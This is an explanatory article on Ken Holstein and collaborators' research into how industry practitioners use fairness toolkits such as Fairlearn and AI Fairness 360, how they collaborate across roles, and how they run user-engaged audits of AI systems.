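# Ken Holstein and colleagues on how practitioners use fairness toolkits and collaborate across roles

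## What fairness toolkits do and why researchers began studying their users

Ken Holstein is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems around them. Much of his work is about people in companies who try to make AI products treat different groups fairly, and the software researchers have written to help them. He and his collaborators, including his former doctoral student Wesley Hanwen Deng, have interviewed these practitioners, watched them work and run an experiment with them.

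Holstein seems to have moved recently from the United States to Switzerland. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, lists him in 2026 as teaching its human-computer interaction course and supervising doctoral students there and at ETH Zurich, but gives no job title. The Federation of American Scientists still describes him as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and one of his current students is there. Deng completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2026 and is now a senior researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, working mainly on how to evaluate generative AI.

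### What a toolkit contains

A fairness toolkit is software that measures differences in how a model treats groups of people and offers methods to reduce them. The model is usually a classifier, a program that has learned from past cases to sort new ones, such as job applicants, into categories, such as worth interviewing or not. To check it, a data scientist supplies the model's prediction for each person, the true answer where there is one, and a sensitive feature, which is a data field such as sex or ethnicity used to assess unfair treatment. The toolkit returns fairness metrics, numbers that express how differently the model treats the groups. It also contains bias mitigation algorithms, which change a model's data, training or outputs to reduce a measured difference.

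IBM released one of the best-known toolkits, AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), in 2018. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, described a first version with more than 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms, which they sorted by the point at which each one intervenes:

- Pre-processing alters the training data before the model learns from it, for example by giving some records more weight.
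- In-processing alters the learning itself, so that the model aims for a smaller gap between groups as well as for accuracy.
- Post-processing leaves the model alone and changes its outputs. A team can apply it to an existing classifier without retraining.

A copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists 15 mitigation methods.

Fairlearn grew out of a project at Microsoft Research in New York. Its main assessment tool computes an ordinary performance measure, such as accuracy, separately for each group. Fairlearn also offers mitigation at the same three stages, and it follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, so that data scientists can use it in a familiar way. Its maintainers write in Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* that its mitigation algorithms address only the kinds of unfairness that the supported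 metrics can quantify.

Both toolkits are still available in 2026, but only Fairlearn has had a recent release. Version 0.14.0 came out in June 2026 and, according to Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* notes, consists of maintenance: support for newer versions of Python, a bug fix and better documentation. AIF360, which IBM moved to the open-source foundation LF AI (2020), had its last release in April 2024, according to a June 2026 comparison by Fairlearn's maintainers. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) examined 61 fairness tools and classed about a third as active; 53% of projects went inactive within three years. AIF360 and Fairlearn were among those with the steadiest following.

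Neither Fairlearn nor AIF360 was built for generative models. Fairlearn's maintainers write that they have not yet looked at using it on image or text data, though its metrics accept the predictions of any classifier. Bellamy and colleagues designed AIF360 for structured data, meaning tables with a row for each person. Many of the toolkits' metrics need a prediction, a correct answer and a group label for every case. Chatbot responses seldom come with all three, so other developers have written separate libraries for language models. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) is a package that collects a model's responses to prompts from the practitioner's own application and computes metrics on them. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) brings together 33 metrics and 14 mitigation methods, some of which examine the model's internal representations instead of its answers.

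### A worked example

Suppose a school district uses a model to flag pupils for tutoring. Groups A and B each have 300 pupils, 100 of whom need help. In group A, the model flags 80 pupils who need help and 40 who do not. In group B, it flags 55 who need help and 20 who do not.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (all pupils flagged) | 120 of 300 = 40% | 75 of 300 = 25% | 15 points |
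| True-positive rate (flagged among those who need help) | 80 of 100 = 80% | 55 of 100 = 55% | 25 points |
| False-positive rate (flagged among those who do not) | 40 of 200 = 20% | 20 of 200 = 10% | 10 points |

The first row gives the metric demographic parity, which a model satisfies when it flags the same percentage of pupils in each group, whatever their actual needs. Here the rates are 40% and 25%, so the demographic parity difference is 15 percentage points.

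Equalized odds uses the other two rows and requires both the true-positive rates and the false-positive rates to match. Fairlearn returns the larger of the two gaps, as its *Common fairness metrics* explains, so the equalized odds difference here is 25 points. Equal opportunity, a looser metric, compares only the true-positive rates and also gives 25 points.

The model overlooks 45 of the 100 group B pupils who need help, against 20 in group A, but it gives group A more needless flags. How the district should weigh these errors depends on how tutoring affects pupils, which the table doesn't show. If tutoring is a pleasant extra, a needless flag does a pupil no harm, and the district should probably worry only about the 25-point gap in overlooked pupils. If tutoring takes pupils out of lessons they enjoy, or marks them as slow, the 10-point gap in needless flags matters too.

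Closing a gap can also leave the underlying problem unsolved. The district could lower the threshold for group B until the model flags 45 more pupils there, which would bring both groups to 120 flagged pupils and the demographic parity difference to zero. But if none of those 45 pupils needs tutoring, group B's true-positive rate stays at 55%, and the 45 struggling pupils the model had already missed still get no tutoring.

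The metrics can also conflict. In the example, need is equally common in both groups, so a model with equalized odds would also have demographic parity. If 150 pupils in group B needed help instead of 100, a model that flagged 80% of the pupils who need help and 20% of those who don't in each group would still have equalized odds. But it would flag 120 pupils in group B who need help and 30 who don't, which is half the group, compared with 40% of group A, so it would not have demographic parity. Bellamy and colleagues cite a proof that no model can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and they say they included so many metrics in AIF360 because no single one is best.

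The true-positive rate also depends on how the 100 pupils "who need help" were identified. If the figure rests on teachers' referrals, and teachers tend to overlook struggling pupils in group B, then the rate measures agreement with the teachers. The Fairlearn maintainers make the general point that equalized odds assumes the recorded outcome is a good measure of what people care about.

Deleting the sensitive feature from the data does not make a model fair. Researchers call the belief that it does "fairness through unawareness". Other fields carry much of the same information (in the United States, ZIP code correlates with race), and a model will pick up the connection. Deleting the feature would also remove the column the district needs to draw up the table.

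### What practitioners needed in 2019

By 2018 researchers had produced many fairness metrics and algorithms but knew little about whether product teams could use them. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) investigated this question in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. Holstein began the work as a summer intern at Microsoft Research, where his co-authors Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Hal Daumé III, Miroslav Dudík and Hanna Wallach were based. The group presented it at the CHI conference in May 2019. They knew of only one earlier study of this kind, which concerned the public sector.

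The group interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 teams at 10 companies. Six were product managers who gave short preliminary interviews. The other 29, from 19 teams, went through their product's development stage by stage and recalled fairness problems they had run into. At each stage, the interviewers asked what they would have asked an oracle that could answer any question, to get them to talk about needs for which they knew of no existing tool. The group then ran an anonymous survey of 267 practitioners to test how widely the interviewees' concerns were shared.

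The clearest mismatch between research and practice was over data. Fairness research mostly took the training data as fixed and tried to correct the model, while interviewees usually looked to the data first. In the survey, 65% of respondents said their teams had some control over data collection. Only 21% worked on teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem they had found. Of these, 73% had tried collecting more data, the most common remedy. They had little guidance for doing so, and one product manager described estimating how much extra data a fix would take as "hope and trial and error".

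The standard methods require a team to know each person's sensitive features, such as sex or ethnicity, and many teams did not. Companies working with American schoolchildren, for example, typically could not collect such information. Of the respondents who saw the question (69% of the sample), 70% said that tools for checking fairness without individual-level demographics would be very or extremely useful. One hiring team built a program to guess sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but found it buggy and decided not to use it.

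Available metrics often did not fit the product either. They suited decisions such as hiring, where a system gives or withholds something. Teams working on search engines, chatbots and image captioning worried more about demeaning associations and harms that arise over a whole conversation. One captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses. The team fixed this by replacing both words with "healthcare professional", a design change that no bias mitigation algorithm would have produced. Among respondents who saw the questions, 23% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness metrics, and 20% said the same of automated fairness tests. Both figures come from a small group, since only 26% of the sample got that far in the survey, and 23% of them is about 16 people.

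A toolkit compares the groups that its user names, and interviewees were often unsure which groups to name. One technical director suggested that for essay-grading software, the division that matters might be between native and non-native speakers. Of the respondents who were asked, 62% wanted help identifying the relevant groups. Without that help, teams tended to learn of problems from customers. One software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Among respondents, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after release.

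The last mismatch concerned organisational support rather than software. Only 21% of respondents said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all". Most interviewees reported that their organisations did not generally reward them for work on fairness, and many did it on their own time. The participants were probably unusually willing to work on fairness, because the researchers had sought out teams whose products had already attracted bad press. The study is therefore good evidence of what hinders practitioners who want to act, but weaker evidence about other practitioners.

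Some of these gaps remain in Fairlearn in 2026. Its maintainers now advise that gathering better data may help more than changing the model, much as the interviewees had said, but they have no concrete plans for Fairlearn to detect bias in datasets. They focus on harms from unequal allocation and unequal quality of service, and leave out the demeaning associations that troubled the search and captioning teams. Fairlearn's metric functions also still take a sensitive feature for each individual.

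### The first studies of the toolkits themselves

The 2019 study examined what practitioners lacked when toolkits were only starting to appear. Two studies published in 2021 examined the toolkits themselves. In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared what the existing packages could do and assessed whether they were fit for commercial use. They found gaps between the software and the needs practitioners described. Mim and colleagues (2025) cite Lee and Singh's study for the more basic problem that many potential users do not know what tools exist.

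In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) had 20 practitioners use fairness toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario, and gathered their views through a survey and interviews. The toolkits strongly influenced participants' decisions, so the way toolkits are presented matters a good deal. Participants had many criticisms of the presentation, and the researchers turned the feedback into a rubric for judging toolkits.

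Richardson and colleagues based their conclusions on surveys and interviews, while Lee and Singh compared the software with practitioners' needs. People's reports about a tool don't reliably show what they do with it at each step of a task. A practitioner may give a sensible opinion of a finished chart but be unable to produce it, or may produce it from the wrong columns without noticing. To find such problems, researchers had to watch practitioners use a toolkit and hear their reasoning as they worked, as Deng, Holstein and others did in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022).

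## Watching practitioners try Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360

For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Holstein and five co-authors ran a think-aloud study, in which participants say what they are thinking while they do a task. They looked for people who had faced fairness problems in their own work but had never used a fairness toolkit, so they could watch them try one for the first time. Forty-one practitioners answered the recruitment message, 12 came to an interview and 11 finished it. The participants worked in fields such as finance, retail, legal technology and the public sector, mostly in the United States and Britain, and averaged three years of machine learning experience.

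Each participant first spent 30 to 60 minutes working alone with data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools, including their grades, sex, address and parents' education and jobs. The task was to build a model that predicted pupils' future performance, so that teachers could decide who should get tutoring. The researchers avoided the criminal-justice data common in fairness research because they wanted participants to explore something unfamiliar. In the hour-long interview that followed, participants explained their choices and spent about half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AIF360. They then picked one toolkit and tried to write code with it to measure and reduce unfairness.

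The researchers also ran an anonymous online survey of other practitioners. Every question was optional, and between 21 and 56 people answered each one.

### Removing the sensitive feature

Participants began by looking for fields that might be sensitive, relying heavily on their own experience. One, a former teacher, worried about the fields for parents' jobs because teachers may judge a child by how educated the parents are. Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was sensitive. Seven of those nine then tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features such as sex or address.

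This is called fairness through unawareness. None of the seven considered whether a seemingly neutral field might be a proxy, or stand-in, for the sensitive one.

The school district in the worked example could easily make the same mistake. Its model flagged 80% of the struggling pupils in group A and 55% of those in group B. Suppose the district deletes the group field and trains a new model to imitate the old decisions, but the data still include each pupil's neighbourhood. Nine in ten group A pupils live in the west of town, and nine in ten group B pupils live in the east. The old model therefore flagged 77.5% of struggling pupils in the west and 57.5% in the east. If the new model learns those two rates, it will flag 75.5% of group A's struggling pupils and 59.5% of group B's. The gap will shrink only from 25 points to 16, and a few more proxies, such as the language a pupil speaks at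 home, could bring it back towards 25. A district that doesn't want the model to use the group field can leave it out of training but keep it for checking the results.

The toolkits probably didn't cause this misconception, since it surfaced while participants were preparing the data.

### Changing the problem to suit the tool

Seven participants had set up the task as regression, which means predicting a number, such as a pupil's grade. Both toolkits support classification better, and five of the seven switched to it when they realised this. One replaced a linear regression with the classifier from Fairlearn's example notebook because it was easier to have code to follow. Only two people in the study had misgivings about changing a problem to fit the software.

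Classification may well suit this task, since a pupil either gets a tutor or doesn't, but switching to it loses information. If the model labels everyone with a predicted grade below 10 as needing help, a pupil heading for a 9 looks the same as one heading for a 3, which matters if there aren't enough tutors. The switch can also hide unfairness. A model might underestimate every group B pupil by two marks and still classify most of them correctly, so the classification metrics would show little of the error. The participants who switched did so to fit the toolkit, and it would have been luck if the new version also suited the school better.

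Practitioners run into the same limitation at work. One survey respondent had many models that did not make yes-or-no predictions and found little guidance on whether or how to use AIF360 with them.

Most participants copied their code straight from tutorials or documentation. Programmers often do this, but here they also copy the example's choice of metric and sensitive feature. If the district copied a tutorial that measured demographic parity, it would find the 15-point gap in selection rates but miss the 25-point gap among pupils who need help. Only one participant, a data scientist at a Swedish retailer with an academic background in sociology, tried to reason through what a particular metric or sensitive feature would imply.

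### What people wanted from a toolkit

As they explored, participants turned out to want four different things:

- Some wanted to learn about fairness. In the survey, 32 of 39 respondents said they would explore a toolkit to learn concepts and terminology, and 27 to learn how people typically deal with fairness problems.
- Some wanted a quick start. They went looking for a short tutorial or a ready-made notebook before reading anything else.
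- Ten of the 11 said a toolkit must fit their existing pipeline, the chain of programs that prepares data and trains and tests a model. Eight noticed that Fairlearn resembles scikit-learn, which they already used.
- A few wanted source code to build on. One needed methods for a recommendation system, which neither toolkit had. Of 19 survey respondents who would rather build or extend their own tools, 14 said they needed to understand the low-level implementation.

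People still commonly use fairness libraries for learning. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined 204 public code repositories that use these libraries. About 71% were for learning and exploration, such as tutorials and toy projects, and 29% addressed a real problem. The share of serious use may be higher, because companies keep much of their code private. Das and colleagues also read thousands of messages in the libraries' issue trackers, where users were often unsure how to apply the tools or check the results after bias mitigation.

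Participants also wanted advice from people who knew the setting. Several wanted to show their analysis to education or legal experts before building a model, and one wanted to ask the people who compiled the data how they had defined the fields. The participant in Sweden noted that datasets there don't commonly record race, and wanted expert help deciding which features might introduce bias. Of 27 survey respondents, 21 would consult legal and regulatory experts about a fairness problem, 20 would consult experts in the business domain and 14 would consult experts in reputational risk.

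Finally, practitioners wanted results that non-engineers could read. Six participants praised Fairlearn's dashboard, a set of charts that its developers have since dropped. One had been uneasy about a toolkit "doing something to the data" out of sight, but relaxed on seeing the charts. Others thought they would need good visualisations to persuade their organisation's leaders. A survey respondent asked for reports to circulate inside the company and scorecards to show customers and investors.

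Some evidence now suggests that people without technical training can use such displays. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested FairAware, a tool they designed with human resources specialists, on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. Verheyden and colleagues still want such tools to check users' understanding before anyone relies on them for higher-stakes decisions. That seems wise, because seeing which group does worst is easier than judging which gap matters.

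### Hurry, in the study and at work

The survey answers suggest that few respondents' employers had organised fairness work. Only 5 of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, while 15 said it had none and 11 weren't sure. Eleven said their organisation would provide enough time and resources to deal with a fairness concern, and 10 said it wouldn't. When they met a fairness problem, 14 of 24 would look for the fastest available solution. And 22 of 24 called stakeholder demand important in deciding whether to test for fairness at all, so data scientists may not use a toolkit if nobody above them asks about fairness. The importance of stakeholder demand also helps explain the interest in charts for managers.

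Those answers are from 2022, and conditions have improved somewhat. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, including Holstein, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI, the industry's name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy and accountability of AI products. In studies published after 2023, many practitioners described established in-house procedures for fairness testing, and companies had adopted toolkits more widely. Training was still limited and organisational support uneven.

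The think-aloud study may have encouraged participants to copy code, because they had half an hour to learn two toolkits while a researcher watched. But when the researchers raised the time pressure, participants said they would also copy code in their daily work. "There is always a time constraint in the real work," one replied. The answers of the 14 survey respondents who would look for the fastest solution support this.

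That addresses haste reasonably well, but not inexperience with the toolkits. Someone who had used Fairlearn for a month might have stopped relying on the example notebook. Participants also worked alone, whereas in a company a colleague might have questioned the decision to delete the sex variable. The task also assumed that the school should use a model, which, as the researchers acknowledge, left little room to ask whether it should. The study had only 11 participants, recruited through the researchers' contacts and those contacts' networks, so it can show that experienced people can easily make these mistakes, but not how common the mistakes are across the industry.

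### Easy to start, easy to misuse

The researchers based their design proposals closely on what they observed. A toolkit could warn users who are about to make a known mistake, such as deleting a sensitive feature, and offer short lessons when they need them. It could also help users explore their data before they have a model to measure. Its examples could explain the social and legal setting of a problem, which might prompt a data scientist to talk to a colleague in the legal department. The researchers also suggest reports for non-engineers and ways for users to find experts through the toolkit's online community.

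The researchers admit that some of these aims conflict. Busy practitioners will ignore a toolkit that takes long to learn, but one that produces a result in five minutes makes it easy to skip the thinking. They want toolkits to be quick to start using, but not so quick that this "promotes irresponsible use". They suggest that warnings and built-in checklists could help, but they did not build or test any.

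Testing whether toolkits make people more or less thoughtful requires a comparison with people who don't have one. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners: 20 had already used Fairlearn or AIF360, and 10 had no practical experience with fairness methods. All 30 talked through how they would build a model to predict hospital readmissions. The 10 newcomers then took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and worked through a second, similar healthcare task.

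Thinking about fairness did not come naturally to the newcomers before the tutorial, but afterwards they discussed which metrics to use and how to reduce a gap. Still, 6 of the 10 took the toolkit at face value, applying every available metric without considering what it meant and declaring a model satisfactory when an often arbitrary metric reached a certain value. So did 4 of the 9 participants with more experience of fairness, and 2 of the 11 with the most. The toolkits had no visible effect on whether people considered other harms, such as those that might come from using a model for that purpose at all. One participant complained that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox".

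Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference between users of the two toolkits. Knowledge gained elsewhere seemed to matter more. Participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the case. Three participants with training in ethics, industrial design or sociology identified more of the relevant harms, which is slight evidence that the sociologist's care in the 2022 study was not a coincidence.

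The interviewers kept asking about harms, which may explain some of the newcomers' progress. One participant credited the conversation more than the toolkit. The comparison is also too small to separate the effects of training, experience and personality, and Balayn and colleagues call for quantitative studies to do that. They also report that practitioners don't always take Fairlearn's existing warnings into account.

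Both studies focused mostly on people who build models in industry. *Inside Fairness Tools*, a poster at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Visual Languages and Human-Centric Computing (VL/HCC), examined the experience of academic practitioners.

### Who adapts a checklist

Checklists pose their own difficulty, because someone has to adapt a general list to a particular product. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt a checklist while thinking aloud. The checklist came out of the group's earlier research and covers an AI system from the first idea to monitoring after launch.

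Adapting it took a lot of work of a kind that employers seldom recognise. Participants had to decide which items applied, add rules from their own field, such as American health privacy law, and turn broad questions into tasks for particular people. One participant liked an item about who gains or loses power through the system, but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it. Participants mostly saw the adapting as a job for product or project managers, who already handled other compliance work, whereas fairness toolkits are for people who write code.

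The effort could start useful conversations. A data science manager in health described going over an ethics checklist with the team at the start of a project. When someone later asked why the data included race or gender, the team could refer back to that discussion and explain that they needed those fields to measure the model's effect on each group. Seven participants in the 2022 study, working alone, had missed this point.

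The evidence is partly hypothetical, since seven of the 13 participants had never used a checklist of any kind and were describing how they would use one. But uncertainty over who was in charge came up in nearly every interview. One participant told Madaio and colleagues that they wanted a trained adviser to review each completed checklist, and that they didn't know who would have the authority to stop a product if its fairness assessment went badly.

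## What practitioners say about collaborating across roles and with users

The 2022 study found that fairness toolkits mainly serve engineers working alone. But dealing with a fairness problem usually takes several people. A data scientist can measure a gap between groups, a user researcher may know which errors upset people, and a product manager decides whether there is time to fix them. Companies call work shared across jobs cross-functional collaboration. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners how they manage it. Holstein was a co-author, as was Michael Madaio, who led the checklist study.

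Holstein and colleagues recruited 23 people in seven roles at 17 companies, including data scientists, designers, product managers and subject experts. All had worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles. In interviews of about an hour, 17 of them described disagreements between roles and how they had tried to resolve them. Twelve people, including six interviewees, then took part in five small workshops. In the later workshops, participants mapped how their team builds a product, noted who was missing at each stage, and sketched an ideal version together.

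### Bridging

Deng and colleagues use "bridging" for the work of aligning how different roles understand and evaluate fairness. Participants said that data scientists and engineers tend to judge fairness by a model's outputs. Designers and product managers know more about what worries customers, but may not know how to turn those concerns into a test.

One product manager turned some of the team's regular all-hands meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where the team went through the ways the model could fail and what its false positives and false negatives would mean in actual use. For each step of building the model, the product side set a fairness requirement and the engineers wrote guidance on how to meet it. In similar sessions elsewhere, a designer sketched diagrams during the discussion to show how colleagues' different evaluations were connected. The designer said people started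 to collaborate because "they finally understood each other's goals".

In the school district example, someone who talks to families could report at such a meeting that parents in group A are complaining about tutoring their children don't need. That would give the data scientist a reason to track needless flags as well as the larger gap in overlooked pupils.

Other participants wrote documents to help people work across roles. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained metrics such as equalized odds and demographic parity using real situations from the company's services. The product manager who ran the co-evaluation meetings also annotated the company's general fairness guidelines with examples and questions for one product, a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative.

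Two data scientists in a workshop called similar materials from a designer extremely valuable, so there seems to be demand for them. But Deng and colleagues relied on participants' accounts and did not measure whether any product became fairer as a result.

### Piggybacking

Participants whose organisations gave fairness little time or money often attached fairness work to something the organisation already supported. Deng and colleagues call this piggybacking, a term they took from research on environmental and social justice work inside companies.

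One data scientist had written checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company had repeatedly refused to adopt them. It already required every team to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launching a product, so a teammate suggested adding the fairness questions to that. The data scientist said the advantage was that "we don't have to persuade people to fill out this form". People from other teams then got in touch because they wanted to work on fairness too.

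The data scientist still doubted that the arrangement could last, and wanted senior leaders to give fairness its own resources. They also wanted someone to work out where privacy and fairness support each other and where they conflict. One likely conflict is over sensitive features. A privacy reviewer may want a team to hold less data on sex or ethnicity, but the team needs that data to compare groups. The product manager from the co-evaluation meetings had also added small fairness items to privacy procedures, and hoped for a separate fairness assessment when more colleagues supported the idea.

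The other form of piggybacking relied on engineers' respect for numbers. The same product manager scored model features from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those that came without any fairness analysis or explanation. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said. From this description, teams seem to get credit for doing an analysis, whatever it finds. If so, a team could score well with a model that treats groups very differently, as long as the team had measured the difference.

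Participants knew that numbers could be misleading. One product manager used a toolkit to calculate demographic disparity because it made talking to data scientists easier, but admitted "losing a lot of nuances of fairness". Another described showing something quantitative as a "trick to communicate" and doubted it was the best way to represent fairness.

Everyone who piggybacked on privacy procedures worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees. Smaller companies may have no such procedures, and Deng and colleagues leave open what practitioners there could use instead. A scoring system requires fewer formal procedures, but someone with enough standing has to grade colleagues' work. The researchers also worry that the quick results from piggybacking could be for show and leave the company's values unchanged. People have to answer the questions on a mandatory form, but they can do so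 without much thought.

### Invisible labour

Little of this work appeared in anyone's job description, and managers often failed to notice it. Deng and colleagues call it invisible labour. A machine learning engineer at a small consultancy kept getting the same questions about fairness, so they used their spare time to write a crash course for colleagues. The company made it standard reading for new employees. To keep up with the research, the engineer sometimes made several major revisions in a week, which the company's leaders usually overlooked.

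Colleagues also expected fairness to be a one-off job. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer at the last one.

The burden of fairness work fell on the few people who cared enough to take it on, and most organisations did not count it in annual evaluations. A research scientist described engineers walking out of meetings and leaving someone else to turn the discussion into principles. The engineer who wrote the crash course was frustrated that colleagues dodged responsibility but, as a woman of colour, often felt uncomfortable lecturing them about it.

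One product manager ran the co-evaluation meetings, annotated the guidelines, used the scores and added fairness items to privacy procedures. So many of the study's examples come from this one person, which suggests how much a company can depend on a single enthusiast. It also makes the examples weak evidence of how common these tactics are.

Deng and colleagues propose that companies create formal roles for this work and count the time and effort spent on it in their performance indicators, the measures by which they judge employees and teams. But they warn that adapting performance indicators for fairness means trying to quantify something nobody can observe directly. A company could avoid part of that problem by crediting people for running a workshop, without claiming to measure how much fairer the product became, but employees might then hold workshops just for the credit.

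### The engineers' side

These interviews are good evidence of the obstacles that committed practitioners meet and how they try to get around them. But the participants had all chosen to talk about work they cared about, and most were at large technology companies. The interviews cannot show what happens in companies where nobody advocates responsible AI, and they give only one side's account of the friction. The engineers who walked out of those meetings might describe them differently, as might practitioners who have no particular wish to advocate responsible AI.

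For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven big technology companies who build recommender systems, programs that choose which videos, products or posts to show someone. All 11 said their company had a dedicated fairness team, which should have reduced the need for volunteers to help different roles work together, but they still had trouble communicating with it. The fairness teams typically got involved only once a model was in live testing. They sometimes commented on outdated designs or used terms the engineers didn't know.

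All 11 engineers spent 10% or less of their working time on fairness, and most could decide for themselves whether to act on the fairness team's comments. One said that their team would normally just remove a feature from the model if asked, but that anything laborious would need a broader discussion. Removing a feature may be the easiest request to meet, but it can leave proxies for it in the model.

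The same engineers got on well with their legal teams, who joined projects early and gave clear instructions with reasons. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no,'" one said. Fairness teams could also join early, but they would find it harder to give such clear instructions. A lawyer can forbid the use of a data field, but whether a gap between groups is acceptable depends on the product. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that rigid rules may not be workable for fairness.

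Yan and colleagues' findings support the collaboration study's account of scarce time and poor communication. They also suggest that creating formal roles, as Deng and colleagues propose, won't be enough if the people in those roles join projects late and engineers are free to ignore them. Yan and colleagues did not interview the fairness teams. They spoke to the engineers in 2022, so they can't show whether matters have improved since.

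In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions from interviews with 21 fairness experts in academia and industry. They identified three constraints on evaluating fairness in companies: competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win colleagues' support. Under these constraints, practitioners settle for a satisfactory evaluation instead of an ideal one. Smith calls this "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term, in her dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025).

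Piggybacking fits the description well, because a few extra questions on a privacy form were less than the data scientist wanted but more than the company had been willing to accept before. But the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Madaio co-authored both and Smith and colleagues also interviewed people who specialise in fairness.

### Why practitioners turn to users

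Even a team that collaborates well can share blind spots. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Guo and colleagues, again including Holstein, studied user-engaged auditing, in which the users of an AI product help find its harmful behaviour. They interviewed 12 practitioners at nine companies who had tried it. Eleven of the practitioners then helped design an ideal audit report and commented on two imagined processes, one led by developers and the other by users.

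Eight of the 12 practitioners had used open-source toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360 and found that aggregate metrics were not enough. An engineer working on language software could not measure demeaning content without first understanding why people with a certain identity felt offended. Testing within the team also had limits. One team invented fictional profiles to assess its recommendation system from the perspective of Black artists, then realised the profiles contained only the team's own assumptions.

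Five practitioners also wanted to use users' own words to persuade others. One had found that accounts of bad experiences swayed business owners far more than graphs did. But all 12 said they needed clear numbers before leaders and colleagues would act on an audit. When a user researcher offered a complicated story instead of the percentage of users who were unhappy, a product manager called the researcher "distracting and counterproductive".

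A majority vote, the obvious way to reduce reviews to a number, can hide the bias that an audit is meant to find. Suppose 40 people review a chatbot's reply and only two object. The reply would pass, even if those two were the only reviewers from the group it insults. One engineer pointed out that ordinary crowdsourcing discards people who always contradict the rest, though they may matter most in an audit. But a lone objector may also have misunderstood the task, so someone has to read the reviewers' reasons. Practitioners had no efficient way to do this for thousands of reports.

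They also met obstacles higher up in their companies:

- All 12 had trouble collecting demographic information because of privacy and legal concerns, though they needed it to know whose views they were hearing.
- Six worried about publicity. One had seen users hunt for the worst possible output and take it to social media instead of the company. Another said, "This report would be extremely useful if it only goes to us".
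- Eight expected companies to favour some users' complaints over others, often for commercial reasons. One user researcher couldn't get enough resources to test language products with marginalised communities, because colleagues first wanted large-scale data about people whom the company had never considered as users.

Deng and colleagues suggest adopting a practice from computer security in which an outsider reports a flaw privately and publishes it only if the company misses a deadline for fixing it. This could ease some of the fears about publicity while leaving users some leverage. It would do less to reduce the commercial bias, since the company would still choose which complaints to take seriously until the deadline passed. As in the collaboration study, the participants were already committed to the work and mostly worked at large companies, so these obstacles remain even when a team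 is willing.

### WeAudit and its successor

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) then built WeAudit, a website for such audits, where users look for harmful behaviour in an image generator. They can compare the images from two prompts side by side, read examples from past expert audits and see which topics other users have neglected. In a report form, they describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. Users can discuss each other's reports in a forum.

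In the main test, 45 students at an American university spent 40 minutes auditing Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, and could use the forum for another three weeks. They wrote 164 reports. The researchers then had 84 online workers check the reports. All 10 industry practitioners they asked to review the results found the reports useful.

In about three-quarters of the reports, students compared prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they put them next to those for "Indian people" and noticed that the Pakistani images were much worse in quality. The side-by-side display probably helped here, but every student had it, so the test didn't measure how much students would have found without it.

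On average, about 80% of the online workers could understand why a student found an output harmful. In a few cases, though, the whole research team understood the harm but most of the workers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these students came from marginalised groups with few members among the workers. Several practitioners thought the forum could help in such cases, because people explain their disagreements there.

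Race and gender made up 69% of the tags students used for affected groups in WeAudit, even though they were encouraged to explore neglected topics. The students also did invisible labour, trying an average of five sets of prompts for every report they submitted. A company that paid only for reports would leave much of that work unpaid.

The practitioners were also judging reports on a product that wasn't theirs, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that they would act on such reports at work. Several said they would prioritize findings that surprised other users, and one explained that these could cause a stir on social media. Deng and colleagues object that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed.

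Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, adapted the WeAudit process for shopping chatbots. The team, which includes Deng and Holstein, added AI agents that suggest tests, flag possible failures and draft reports. They had 71 people audit both with and without the agents. With the agents, the average success rate of attempts to make the chatbot misbehave rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks.

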